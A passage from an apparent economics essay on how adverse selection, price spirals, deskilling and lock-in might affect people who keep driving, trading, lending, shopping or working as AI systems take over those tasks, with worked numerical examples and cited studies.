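Ordinary car insurance looks most like Case A in how it treats mileage. On a flat premium of $1,000, someone who drives 3,000 miles a year pays 33 cents a mile, while someone who drives 15,000 pays less than 7. Insurers do take some account of mileage, but often not much, so people who drive little have a good reason to leave, and they are cheap to insure.

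In a preliminary draft, *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance*, Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn (2019) studied what happened when MetroMile, a San Francisco start-up, offered low-mileage drivers an alternative. It typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile, measured by a device in the car. Its average customer was at the 27th percentile for distance driven. The draft gives the average for its California customers as 25.1 miles a day in one place and 15.5 in another, compared with 27.7 for the state. The lower figure fits the 27th percentile much better.

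MetroMile's customers already drove little when they chose to pay by the mile, so the pattern did not arise just because per-mile charges made them drive less. The company had lent its device to thousands of people before they bought a policy, so the researchers could see how far they drove. The median test driver covered 20.2 miles a day. Among those who later became customers, the median during the test was 11.6 miles. Their driving rose by about 7 percent after they bought the insurance.

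A MetroMile customer who drove 14.3 miles a day paid about $670 a year, compared with roughly $1,100 for conventional insurance. Anyone who drove less than about 12,000 miles a year would have saved money at those prices, and the average California car was driven 10,110 miles. Yet the researchers' demand estimates included only about 7,300 MetroMile customers among 34.5 million vehicles. Most people had never heard of the company or didn't bother to switch.

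Berry and colleagues then simulated what would happen if that reluctance faded. They divided drivers into low, medium and high mileage groups and assumed that each type of insurance had to break even. Low-mileage drivers left conventional insurance first, so its claims per customer rose, its premium went up, and more people left. The change began slowly and then sped up, and after ten years nearly 80 percent of the market had moved to per-mile insurance.

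This is the clearest published illustration of how car insurance could unravel, but it is not a forecast. Berry and colleagues assumed that customers' aversion to per-mile insurance would shrink steadily to zero over the ten years. If it had stayed at the level they estimated, per-mile insurance would have remained a niche product. Many people in the simulation would have switched even if the conventional premium had stayed the same, because they no longer minded per-mile insurance. The 80 percent figure counts them together with people whom the rising premium drove out. The researchers also lacked full claims data and assumed that high-mileage drivers cost as much per mile as average drivers.

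A driverless taxi resembles per-mile insurance because passengers pay by the trip. Someone who drives 3,000 miles a year could give up a car, along with its insurance and parking, and spend the money on fares. If such people left first, insurers that charged a flat price would lose the customers who are cheapest to insure. This seems the most likely way for Case A to arise in driving, because it doesn't depend on occasional drivers being more careful than anyone else. But occasional drivers can keep driving and pay for insurance by the mile where the law allows it. Only a small number of states allowed it in 2019, according to Berry and colleagues.

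### Two prices in one car

When a car drives itself part of the time, selection can occur among miles as well as among people. Suppose every driver covers 6,000 easy miles a year, with an expected loss of 4 cents each, and 4,000 hard miles, at 9 cents each. The expected loss per driver averages 6 cents a mile, or $600 a year. Half the drivers then let software handle their easy miles, and the insurer prices those miles separately.

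Hard miles now make up a larger share of the miles that people still drive, so the average cost of those miles rises to nearly 7 cents. Someone who never uses the software drives as before but pays $686. The insurer could avoid this by charging different rates for easy and hard miles, if it had the data and regulators approved.

The effect is the opposite while insurers charge a single rate for both kinds of driving. If human-driven miles cost 6 cents each to insure, software-driven miles cost 3, and there are equal numbers of each, the shared rate is 4.5 cents. People who always drive themselves then pay less because other customers use the software. Half-price cover for software-driven miles, such as the Lemonade product that Phillips describes, ends that benefit. In this example, separate pricing would raise the human rate by a third, to the 6 cents that human-driven miles cost. Insurers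 that wait for the claims data NAMIC wants may meanwhile charge people who drive themselves slightly less than they cost to insure.

### Fewer new drivers

If young people stopped learning to drive, the pool of human drivers would resemble a closed block like Prudential's CHIP, which stopped taking new members. Without new drivers, who are expensive to insure, the pool's average cost would fall at first, but it could rise later as the remaining drivers aged.

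Suppose young drivers cost $1,500 a year to insure, middle-aged drivers $800 and old drivers $1,200, with equal numbers of each, so the average is $1,167. A generation after the last new driver joined, only the middle-aged and old would be left, at an average of $1,000. A generation later, everyone would be old and the average would be $1,200. Ageing alone would have raised the premium by about 3 percent over two generations.

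Drivers would also be less likely than CHIP's sick members to get stuck with one insurer. In Jin and Vasserman's data, between 5 and 20 percent of drivers left the insurer at the end of each period. A safe older driver could move to a company that charged less, as long as enough companies still wanted to insure human drivers.

### Fixed costs over fewer people

Premiums can rise as a pool shrinks, even if every driver in it is equally safe. If an insurer has fixed costs of $10,000, it needs $100 from each of 100 customers to cover them, but $1,000 from each of 10. Risk rating doesn't prevent this increase, because fixed costs don't depend on the customer's risk.

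The careful drivers in Case C would pay up to $1,100 to drive, which is the $400 price of AI plus the $700 that driving is worth to them. Their expected loss is $600, so each would pay up to $500 toward fixed costs. The pool's fixed costs are $10,000, so it can shrink from 100 people to 20 before the price exceeds what they would pay. If one more person leaves, each share rises above $500 and all the others leave too. This final price spiral happens without adverse selection.

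Berry and colleagues include fixed costs in their equation for insurers' profits but set them to zero for simplicity, so their simulation leaves out this effect. The effect would probably be small until human driving became rare. American car insurers collected $267 billion in premiums in 2017, and even a tenth of that would cover a lot of administration. Insurers could also share some costs, such as claims staff, between human-driven and AI-driven cars. The costs that only human drivers create, such as checking their records, would be harder to share.

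Small pools are also less predictable. If each driver makes a claim once in ten years, an insurer with 10,000 customers expects 1,000 claims a year and will usually get between about 940 and 1,060. An insurer with 100 customers expects 10 claims but could easily get 4 or 16. The smaller insurer therefore has to hold more money in reserve for each customer, or pay a larger insurer to take some of the risk.

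### Would courts expect people to drive like machines?

Courts might begin to expect a careful person to avoid any crash that AI could have avoided. Suppose courts now hold drivers liable for half of their crashes, and a stricter standard raises that to three quarters. Drivers' expected liability costs would rise by half even if they drove the same way, and careful drivers would pay more too.

Most of the proposals that Weil and colleagues describe would instead hold machines to a human standard. The legal scholars Lemley and Casey want courts to judge self-driving cars by the standard that applies to human drivers, and Anderson and Brown suggest a "reasonable human driver" test for them. Neither proposal would change the duties of human drivers.

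Weil and colleagues also cite *Brouse v. United States*, a case about a collision between two planes, one of which was flying under automatic control. The court held that the people in charge of that plane still had to keep a constant lookout. The ruling shows that automation does not necessarily reduce what the law expects of people. But it concerns people who supervise a machine, and doesn't suggest that someone is careless merely for choosing to fly or drive by hand.

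A higher standard for human drivers is therefore possible, but it has little support so far. It would also shift some costs among human drivers rather than add to their total. When two human drivers collide and a court blames one of them more, the other's insurer may pay less. Human drivers as a group would pay more mainly for crashes with driverless cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

### Safer traffic helps human drivers too

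A driver's premium depends partly on how other people drive, because human drivers would have fewer crashes if the cars around them were safer. As a rough measure of how many fewer, Waymo cars in the IIHS data were involved in 64 percent fewer two-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers were. Almost all the other traffic was human-driven, so people seem to collide with a Waymo much less often than with one another, given the same amount of traffic.

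Two-vehicle crashes made up about 70 percent of human drivers' crashes. If half of all cars drove like Waymo's, and nothing else changed, each remaining human driver would have about 32 percent fewer two-vehicle crashes and 22 percent fewer crashes overall.

That would be enough to stop the spiral in Case A. When the careful half of drivers switch, AI drives half the cars. If costs fell in line with crashes, a careless driver's expected loss would drop from $1,400 to about $1,090. The careless will pay up to $1,300 to keep driving, so they would not switch. Their premium would settle about $90 higher than before anyone switched, instead of $400 higher.

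The estimate may be too generous. Waymo's slower roads could explain some of the difference, and its expensive sensors could mean a bigger bill for a driver who hits one of its cars. The evidence is also weaker for crashes in which another driver runs into the back of a Waymo car, the type in which the human is most clearly to blame. The 40 percent reduction in these crashes is based on only 13 of them, and the true change could be anywhere from a 65 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. Teoh and colleagues add that driverless taxis might increase total traffic, which could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

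### Premiums in Waymo's cities

No published data appear to show that driverless cars have raised human drivers' premiums, even in the cities where those cars are most common. Nor has anyone shown that safer traffic has lowered premiums there.

Driverless cars are probably still too rare to have either effect. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, or roughly 4,400 for every mile that Waymo drove. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. Even if all of them had fallen within the study's period and places, Waymo would have driven only about one mile for every 800 that people drove. Replacing that many miles of careful people's driving would barely have changed the average risk of the remaining human drivers.

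Repair costs and lawsuits raise premiums even in cities without driverless cars, so a rise in Phoenix premiums would not prove adverse selection. A good test would track premiums for drivers of the same age, record and mileage in Phoenix and in a similar city that Waymo had not entered. If adverse selection were happening, premiums would rise faster in Phoenix as more people switched, and the people who switched would have made fewer claims beforehand than those who kept driving. Researchers could calculate the premiums from insurers' published pricing rules, but only the insurers have the claims data.

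## Could the same thing happen in markets other than insurance?

Car insurers can charge a careless driver more than a careful one, but a stock market dealer usually has to offer everyone the same price, often without knowing who they are trading with. Lenders, shops and employers face versions of the same problem, so adverse selection could in principle push people out of those markets too.

### Dealers and better-informed traders

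A dealer, or market maker, offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the gap between the two prices is called the spread. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, summarises a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom that explains the spread as compensation for adverse selection. Some customers know more about the share than the dealer does, so the dealer loses money to them and recovers it from everybody else through the spread.

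Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $99 or $101, and one trader in ten knows which. The other nine buy or sell at random, perhaps because they have savings to invest or bills to pay. When someone wants to buy, there is a 55 percent chance that the share is worth $101, so the dealer breaks even by selling at $100.10. By the same reasoning, the dealer pays $99.90 to someone who wants to sell, so the spread between the two prices is 20 cents.

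If half of the uninformed traders stop trading, the spread rises to about 36 cents. If they all stop, the dealer has to charge $101 and pay $99, and nobody gains by trading. The spread is like an insurance premium, and the uninformed traders are like low-risk customers. Those with the least pressing reasons to trade leave first. Aldridge cites a 1992 paper in which Madhavan describes how informed trading can become severe enough to shut down a market where people trade continuously.

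### Racing to trade at old prices

Dealers can also lose money to traders who have no private information. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) showed that securities whose prices normally move together stop doing so over thousandths of a second. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, funds that track the same index briefly remain on sale elsewhere at the old price. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive gets the trade. The dealer rushes to cancel its old offer while other firms rush to accept it.

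Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they don't show these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including the failed ones. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and the winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in those shares.

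The average race was worth only about £2, but total race profits came to about 53 pence for every £10,000 traded outside races. Investors paid just over £3 in total spread on the same amount. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading 17 percent cheaper, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

### Why human dealers disappeared

People on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s. By the end of the 2000s, according to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues. Trading became cheaper over this period, and Aquilina and colleagues date most of the improvement to between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Competition from a cheaper technology would produce that result, whereas an adverse selection spiral should have widened spreads as it drove human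 dealers out.

We can't settle the question from average spreads alone because, like the average car premium, they could have fallen while human dealers needed ever wider spreads to cover their losses. The London races took place among machines, years after most human dealers had gone, so we can't infer from their cost how much those dealers had been losing, though a person would certainly lose a race measured in millionths of a second.

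A better reason to doubt that a spiral occurred is that slow firms can, in theory, go on making markets alongside fast ones, as Aquilina and colleagues show. Suppose there are five fast firms, and an out-of-date offer is worth $1 to whoever takes it. A slow firm that posts the offer loses the dollar every time. A fast firm cancels in time once in five races, so it loses 80 cents on average. But by posting the offer it also gives up a one-in-five chance of taking someone else's, which is worth 20 cents. Posting therefore costs either firm $1, and both need the same spread. In the London data, firms outside the six most active racers had posted about 58 percent of the offers that racers took.

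A slow dealer in this model already loses every race, so it also loses no more when other slow dealers leave, and the loop that drives a death spiral is missing. Human dealers probably left because machines did the same work for less, which is the relative price effect. Losses to faster machines added to slower dealers' costs, whereas driverless cars may make the roads safer for people who still drive.

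Investors don't seem to have left because of the races either. In 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading, which, unlike the auctions, gives an advantage to orders that arrive a moment earlier. Aldridge cites research by Lee and colleagues showing that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

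Market makers can withdraw much more quickly than motorists can stop driving. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) predicts that even fast firms will offer fewer trades when out-of-date prices become more common. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, high-frequency firms amplified the fall in prices as offers to trade vanished, though they did not start it. Most prices recovered within the hour.

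### Lenders who would rather refuse

In lending, the interest rate corresponds to the insurance premium. Stiglitz and Weiss explained in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981) why a bank may refuse a borrower who is willing to pay a higher rate.

Suppose equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers each want $100 for a year, and the bank can't tell them apart. A safe borrower's project will return $120. A risky borrower's project has a 75 percent chance of returning $130 and otherwise returns nothing. At 20 percent interest, both kinds are willing to borrow. The bank gets back $120 from each safe borrower and an average of $90 from each risky one, for an overall average of $105 per loan.

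Safe borrowers drop out if the rate rises above 20 percent, because they would owe more than they earned. The bank would then lose money whatever rate it charged, since a risky borrower can repay at most $130, and at most $97.50 on average. If more people want loans than the bank has money for, it does better to keep the rate at 20 percent and refuse some of them. Stiglitz and Weiss add that a higher rate can tempt a borrower to choose a riskier project, because the bank bears much of the loss if the project fails.

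When a bank raises its interest rate, the safest borrowers leave first, as the argument about AI requires. But a bank that foresees this stops raising the rate, so the rate doesn't spiral upward, and some people can't get a loan at all. Hendren found that insurers similarly rejected applicants instead of quoting them a high premium. Credit records and collateral reduce the problem by helping banks tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

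### People and AI agents at the checkout

AI agents now choose and buy things for people. A shop pays a fee on each card sale and covers many chargebacks, which are payments that the buyer's bank reverses after a dispute. It recovers these costs through its prices, so all its customers share them. The shared costs act like an insurance premium. If purchases by AI agents led to fewer disputes and carried lower fees, people who still did their own shopping could in theory pay more.

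Card networks already vary their fees with risk. Visa (2025) publishes its US rates for the fee that goes to the cardholder's bank. On a $100 purchase with a standard rewards card, the fee is $1.75 if the buyer presents the card in a shop and $2.14 if not, as in most online orders. For many online purchases, that fee is 10 cents lower if a secure token replaces the card number. The largest retailers can get lower rates if buyers dispute no more than 2 in every 10,000 transactions.

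None of Visa's consumer credit rates depended on whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. If agents did get the in-store rate, the shop would save only 39 cents on a $100 order. Even if the shop passed on the whole saving, few people would give up doing their own shopping for that.

However, the networks have begun to build what they would need to price agents separately. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a system that registers and verifies each agent and gives it special tokens, so that everyone handling a payment can tell an agent is involved. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules have explicitly covered agent purchases since April 2026 and require identity checks and a token. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that the two networks are also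 working on a shared way to identify agents.

In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh proposes giving each agent a reputation score based partly on how often its purchases end in returns or chargebacks. This would amount to risk rating for AI buyers. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay, which sells software for detecting agents.

It isn't yet clear whether people or agents cost less to serve as buyers. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, points out that Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no separate code for disputes about agents. This makes it harder to compare how often people dispute their own purchases and those made by their agents.

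A low dispute rate might also mean only that customers have weaker rights. FBT Gibbons imagines an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under American rules on electronic transfers, the purchase may count as authorised because the customer gave the agent access, so the customer would bear the loss. The agent would then look cheap to the bank because the customer was paying for its mistakes.

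Other arrangements would move the cost elsewhere. In April 2026 American Express promised to start protecting eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sends proof of what the customer wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Suresh says the card industry has not settled who pays for such mistakes. The cardholder's bank generally bears the loss from ordinary fraud if the agent used a valid token.

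For now, banks are more likely to refuse an AI agent's payment than a person's. Their fraud checks look for signs of a human buyer, such as a typing rhythm, which an agent running in a data centre doesn't produce. FBT Gibbons explains that the bank may then send a code by text message, which the agent can't receive, so the payment fails. Shoppers are wary too, and only 23 percent of Americans in a survey by Visa (2026) trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

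A real spiral would most likely start with AI agents no longer paying by card. Chargebacks work like insurance for buyers, and card fees help to pay for them. FBT Gibbons describes a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the value of a currency, with no right to a chargeback. Customers who rarely dispute a purchase would give up the least by paying this way. If shops offered them a discount for doing so, a larger share of the remaining card payments would be disputed, and card fees might rise for everyone who still used cards. There appears to be no published evidence that this is happening.

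### When strong workers leave

An employer who can't tell good workers from bad ones has to offer them all a wage based on their average output. The strongest workers are the most underpaid at that wage, so they leave first if they have somewhere better to go. Their leaving would lower the average output and therefore the wage, whereas a spiral in insurance raises the premium.

AI could start such a spiral by becoming a slightly better deal for employers than human workers. Suppose three equal groups of workers produce $40, $60 and $80 an hour, and could earn $30, $48 and $58 elsewhere. Competition sets the wage at $60, their average output, and everyone stays. Then an AI agent becomes available that would earn the employer $5 an hour after its own cost. To compete with it, people have to accept $5 less than their average output, so the wage falls to $55.

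The strongest workers now leave for $58. The others produce $50 on average, so the wage falls to $45, and the middle group leaves for $48. Only the weakest workers remain, and their wage settles at $35. The first $5 of the wage drop was the relative price effect, and the other $20 was the selection effect.

If the employer could recognise each worker's ability, it would pay $35, $55 and $75, and nobody would leave. Employers do know something about ability from qualifications, references and past work, and they learn more after hiring. They can also pay by results. No published study appears to have documented AI causing such a spiral.

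### Employers' doubts about AI agents

Employers may currently know even less about AI agents than about people. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* that this uncertainty could slow the adoption of agents and reduce what clients will pay for them. In their model, a client can't observe an agent's ability or effort, so payment can depend only on the result. They also point out that many AI companies charge by the amount of text their systems process, which rewards unnecessarily long answers.

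Suppose half of the AI agents for sale do work worth $50 per job, and the other half make mistakes that leave the client $20 worse off. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most $15, the average. If a good agent costs $20 per job to run, its seller withdraws it. Only bad agents remain, so clients stop hiring agents. Adverse selection then keeps the work with humans, even though half of the agents were worth hiring.

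Zhang and colleagues offer an argument and a model rather than data on real hiring. They expect reputation to ease the problem, but agents that nobody hires can't build a record or learn from experience. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, already serve as a kind of certificate, though good scores don't always mean good performance on real work.

Once clients start to hire an agent, it can build a record faster than a person because many copies can work at the same time. An employer's experience with one copy applies to the others, at least until an update changes how they behave, whereas human applicants have to prove themselves individually. If employers came to know more about agents than about people, strong workers who couldn't prove their ability would be offered the falling average wage, while the best agents could charge what they were worth.

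## How fast could people hand over to AI, and could they take the work back?

Harvard's generous health plan collapsed within three years, while Prudential's closed block took 28 years. The pace depended on how quickly premiums rose and how easily members could leave. The speed at which people hand work over to AI also depends on whether they need new equipment and whether each person decides alone or an employer decides for everyone.

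### What sets the pace

Adverse selection can push people out of a pool only as fast as insurers change their prices. In the earlier example, where the premium climbed from $500 towards $900, it reached $875 on the fourth rise. The car insurance policies that Jin and Vasserman studied lasted six months, so four rises could take two years. But an insurer has to see the claims from its worsened pool before it raises prices again, and in most states a regulator must then approve the new rates. If that added a year to each rise, four rises would take six years.

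Customers also switch slowly. About one American motorist in six changes car insurer in a year. If one in six of the remaining drivers switched to AI each year, half would have switched after about four years and 90% after about 13.

Employers can move much faster, because one decision covers thousands of people. If a company gives the work of 5,000 customer service staff to AI, all 5,000 leave the human pool at once. But this would weaken adverse selection, because strong and weak workers leave together when a firm replaces a whole department. The average risk of the people still doing such work elsewhere changes only if the firm's staff were unusually good or bad.

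### Driving and office work

Even if every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow, replacing the U.S. fleet would take 18 to 22 years, because cars wear out slowly. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million vehicles in the United States. Owners scrap 4.5 percent of them a year, about 13 million, and register about 16 million new ones.

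A gradual change would take longer. If the driverless share of new vehicles rose evenly from zero to 100 percent over ten years, 80 million vehicles would be driverless by the end of the decade, equal to about 28 percent of today's fleet. Replacing the rest would take at least another 13 years. Other countries might change sooner. The average car is under 7 years old in China and nearly 13 in America, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026), though a young fleet can reflect many recent first-time buyers rather than faster replacement.

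People can hand over driving sooner by using driverless taxis, because they don't have to buy another car. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It wants to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even 20,000 would be only one taxi for every 14,000 or so American vehicles. In California, Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, but its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The taxis therefore have to drive almost two miles to replace one mile of private driving.

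But Waymo's fleet is growing fast. If it kept multiplying by five every 14 months, it would reach 12.5 million taxis by late 2032. It couldn't keep up that pace much longer, because Waymo would need more vehicles than Americans now buy. If each taxi replaced five private cars, and every new vehicle from then on were a driverless taxi, the changeover could finish around 2035. That is close to the fastest possible, and it ignores rush hour, when many people need a car at once. The changeover seems more likely to take two decades or more. Software for cars that people already own could speed this up, but a person still has to supervise the Tesla software that Lemonade insures at half price.

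Office work could probably be handed over faster than driving because it needs no new vehicles. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022. Letting a chatbot do a job unsupervised is a much bigger step than using one, and firms would first have to sort out contracts, security checks and insurance. But once AI did the work well and insurers would cover it, an industry could plausibly hand over a line of software-only work in two or three years, about a tenth of the likely time for driving. This is a rough guess, and the new AI exclusions in business insurance could delay the handover.

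### The cost of going back

Someone who still does a task themselves may pay more each year than they would for AI. Call the difference the price gap, and let *v* be what doing the task is worth to them. They leave when the gap exceeds *v*. Going back also costs something, such as refresher lessons or a new licence. If *R* is that cost, spread over the years they expect to keep doing the task, they return only when

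price gap < *v* − *R*

Suppose *v* is $500 and *R* is $300, perhaps because retraining costs $1,500 and the person expects to work for another five years. They leave when the gap passes $500 and return only when it falls below $200.

Between those two figures, whether someone drives depends on whether they have already given it up. At a gap of $300, someone who has never stopped keeps driving, while someone who stopped when the gap was $600 doesn't return, even if they value driving just as much. A temporary rise in premiums can therefore keep people from driving even after premiums fall again.

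Return costs make a spiral harder to undo, but they can also protect the people who stay, as two of the earlier cases show. In Case A, careful drivers left because the insurer charged them $1,000 when their expected loss was $600. Suppose an insurer later finds a way to offer them $600. AI costs $400, so the gap is now $200. They would have stayed at that price, but with an *R* of $300 they don't come back. In Case B, the careless drivers left, the premium fell to $600, and some of those drivers wanted to return. The same *R* would keep them out, and careful drivers would go on paying $600 instead of up to $900.

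*R* probably grows with time away. If it rises by $100 a year, the same person's choice changes like this:

| Years away | *R* | Returns when the price gap is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $400 |
| 3 | $300 | $200 |
| 5 | $500 | $0 |
| 8 | $800 | −$300 |

After five years, the person takes the task back only if AI costs more than doing it themselves. After eight years, AI has to cost over $300 more. *R* can rise even if people forget nothing, because older workers have fewer years left to spread the cost over. The $1,500 course costs $300 a year for someone with five working years left, but $750 a year for someone with two.

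### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

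The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall.

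The doctors' workload also grew. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work could explain the result.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because the number of adenomas per examination did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is much the same proportion as the main measure, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

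After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, lost skill doesn't easily explain it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested more directly what happens when AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

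| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement between the first and last stages almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last stage. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. AI hadn't helped these doctors, and they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

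Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though it studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

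Short experiments find clearer effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for 12 problems and then lost it solved fewer of the later problems, and skipped more, than people who never had it. The first experiment may have let weaker people into the AI group, because they could use AI on the problems that screened such people out of the other group. A second experiment addressed this flaw. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but people who were struggling had more reason to ask.

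How people use AI also matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites earlier work in which assistants that held back answers prevented losses in performance. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the most straightforward harm to repair, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced.

The evidence so far suggests a fairly small *R* for experienced people who return within months. But the doctors in Poland and Norway never stopped doing colonoscopies. Someone who hands over driving completely gets no practice, so these studies can't show how well that person would drive ten years later.

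### People who never learn

*R* is much higher for someone who never learned the task, because it includes the full cost of training. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns of "never-skilling", in which doctors rely on AI before mastering the basics. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off.

Training can also become harder to find. A driving school with fewer pupils must spread fixed costs such as rent over fewer lessons, so it charges more or closes. Suppose careers last 40 years, a profession has equal numbers of people of every working age, and nobody new joins. After two years, 95 percent of its members are still of working age, but after 20 years only half are. So a fast handover may be easier to reverse than a slow one, provided people recognise the mistake soon.

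### Missing records and missing steering wheels

A motorist who gives up driving stops building a driving record. In the earlier example of careful and careless drivers, a driver with five claim-free years has an expected loss of about $920, compared with $1,000 for a driver with no record. If an insurer ignored a returning driver's old record, the premium would be about $80 higher at first.

Insurers would also know less about human drivers in general. The credibility formula that Jang applied to Waymo gives less weight to a record based on less experience. Insurers with few recent claims from human drivers would have to rely on older claims, from when more people drove, and might charge extra for the uncertainty. There appears to be no published estimate of how much this would add to premiums.

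People can't take over some systems at all, such as a car with no steering wheel. A former share dealer may remember the job perfectly but still can't compete with machines in the London races.

### Technological lock-in

People may also stick with a technology because many others use it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns and Lock-in by Historical Events*. In his model, people take turns choosing between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because users learn to get more out of it, producers cut their costs as they grow, and compatible products appear.

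Suppose half of all people value technology A at $10 and technology B at $6, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier adopter adds $1 to a technology's value. People arrive in random order, so one technology will eventually get ahead by chance. Once A leads by five adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, because $6 plus the $5 lead is more than $10. Everyone who arrives later also chooses A. If B would have improved faster with use, people can end up stuck with the worse technology.

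Something similar could happen with driving if AI gets cheaper and better with every mile it drives while human driving stays the same. Each person who switches to AI would widen the price gap for those still driving themselves, which would encourage more of them to switch even without adverse selection.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's idea to the choice between checking AI's work and accepting it unchecked. Hila treats the two-person case as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each person might get 3 points if both check and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, that person gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each person does better by not checking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both check than if neither does.

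For a larger group, Hila writes the payoff from delegating as

*U* = *P*(*n*) ÷ *C* + *rn*

*n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved, and *r* is the benefit from each additional person who delegates. In Arthur's model, wider adoption always raises the payoff. Hila expects quality to fall once enough people delegate, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

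People may keep delegating even if this makes unchecked work worse. Suppose checked work has a quality of 90 and takes 9 units of effort, so it returns 10 points of quality per unit of effort. Unchecked work has a quality of 80 and takes 4 units, so it returns 20. If widespread delegation lowers the quality of unchecked work to 50, it still returns 12.5, which is more than checked work does, even before counting the benefit of doing what everyone else does.

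Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in. Careful users join in because they can't keep up with people who skip the checks. In the insurance argument, by contrast, careful people leave the human pool first, and others follow because the premium rises.

Hila also describes two better outcomes, in which a stubborn minority keeps checking or institutions require checking through audits and rules on disclosing AI use. Delegation lock-in can break down if too many errors go unnoticed. Hila offers no data on how often people behave in these ways, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

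### When people can opt out

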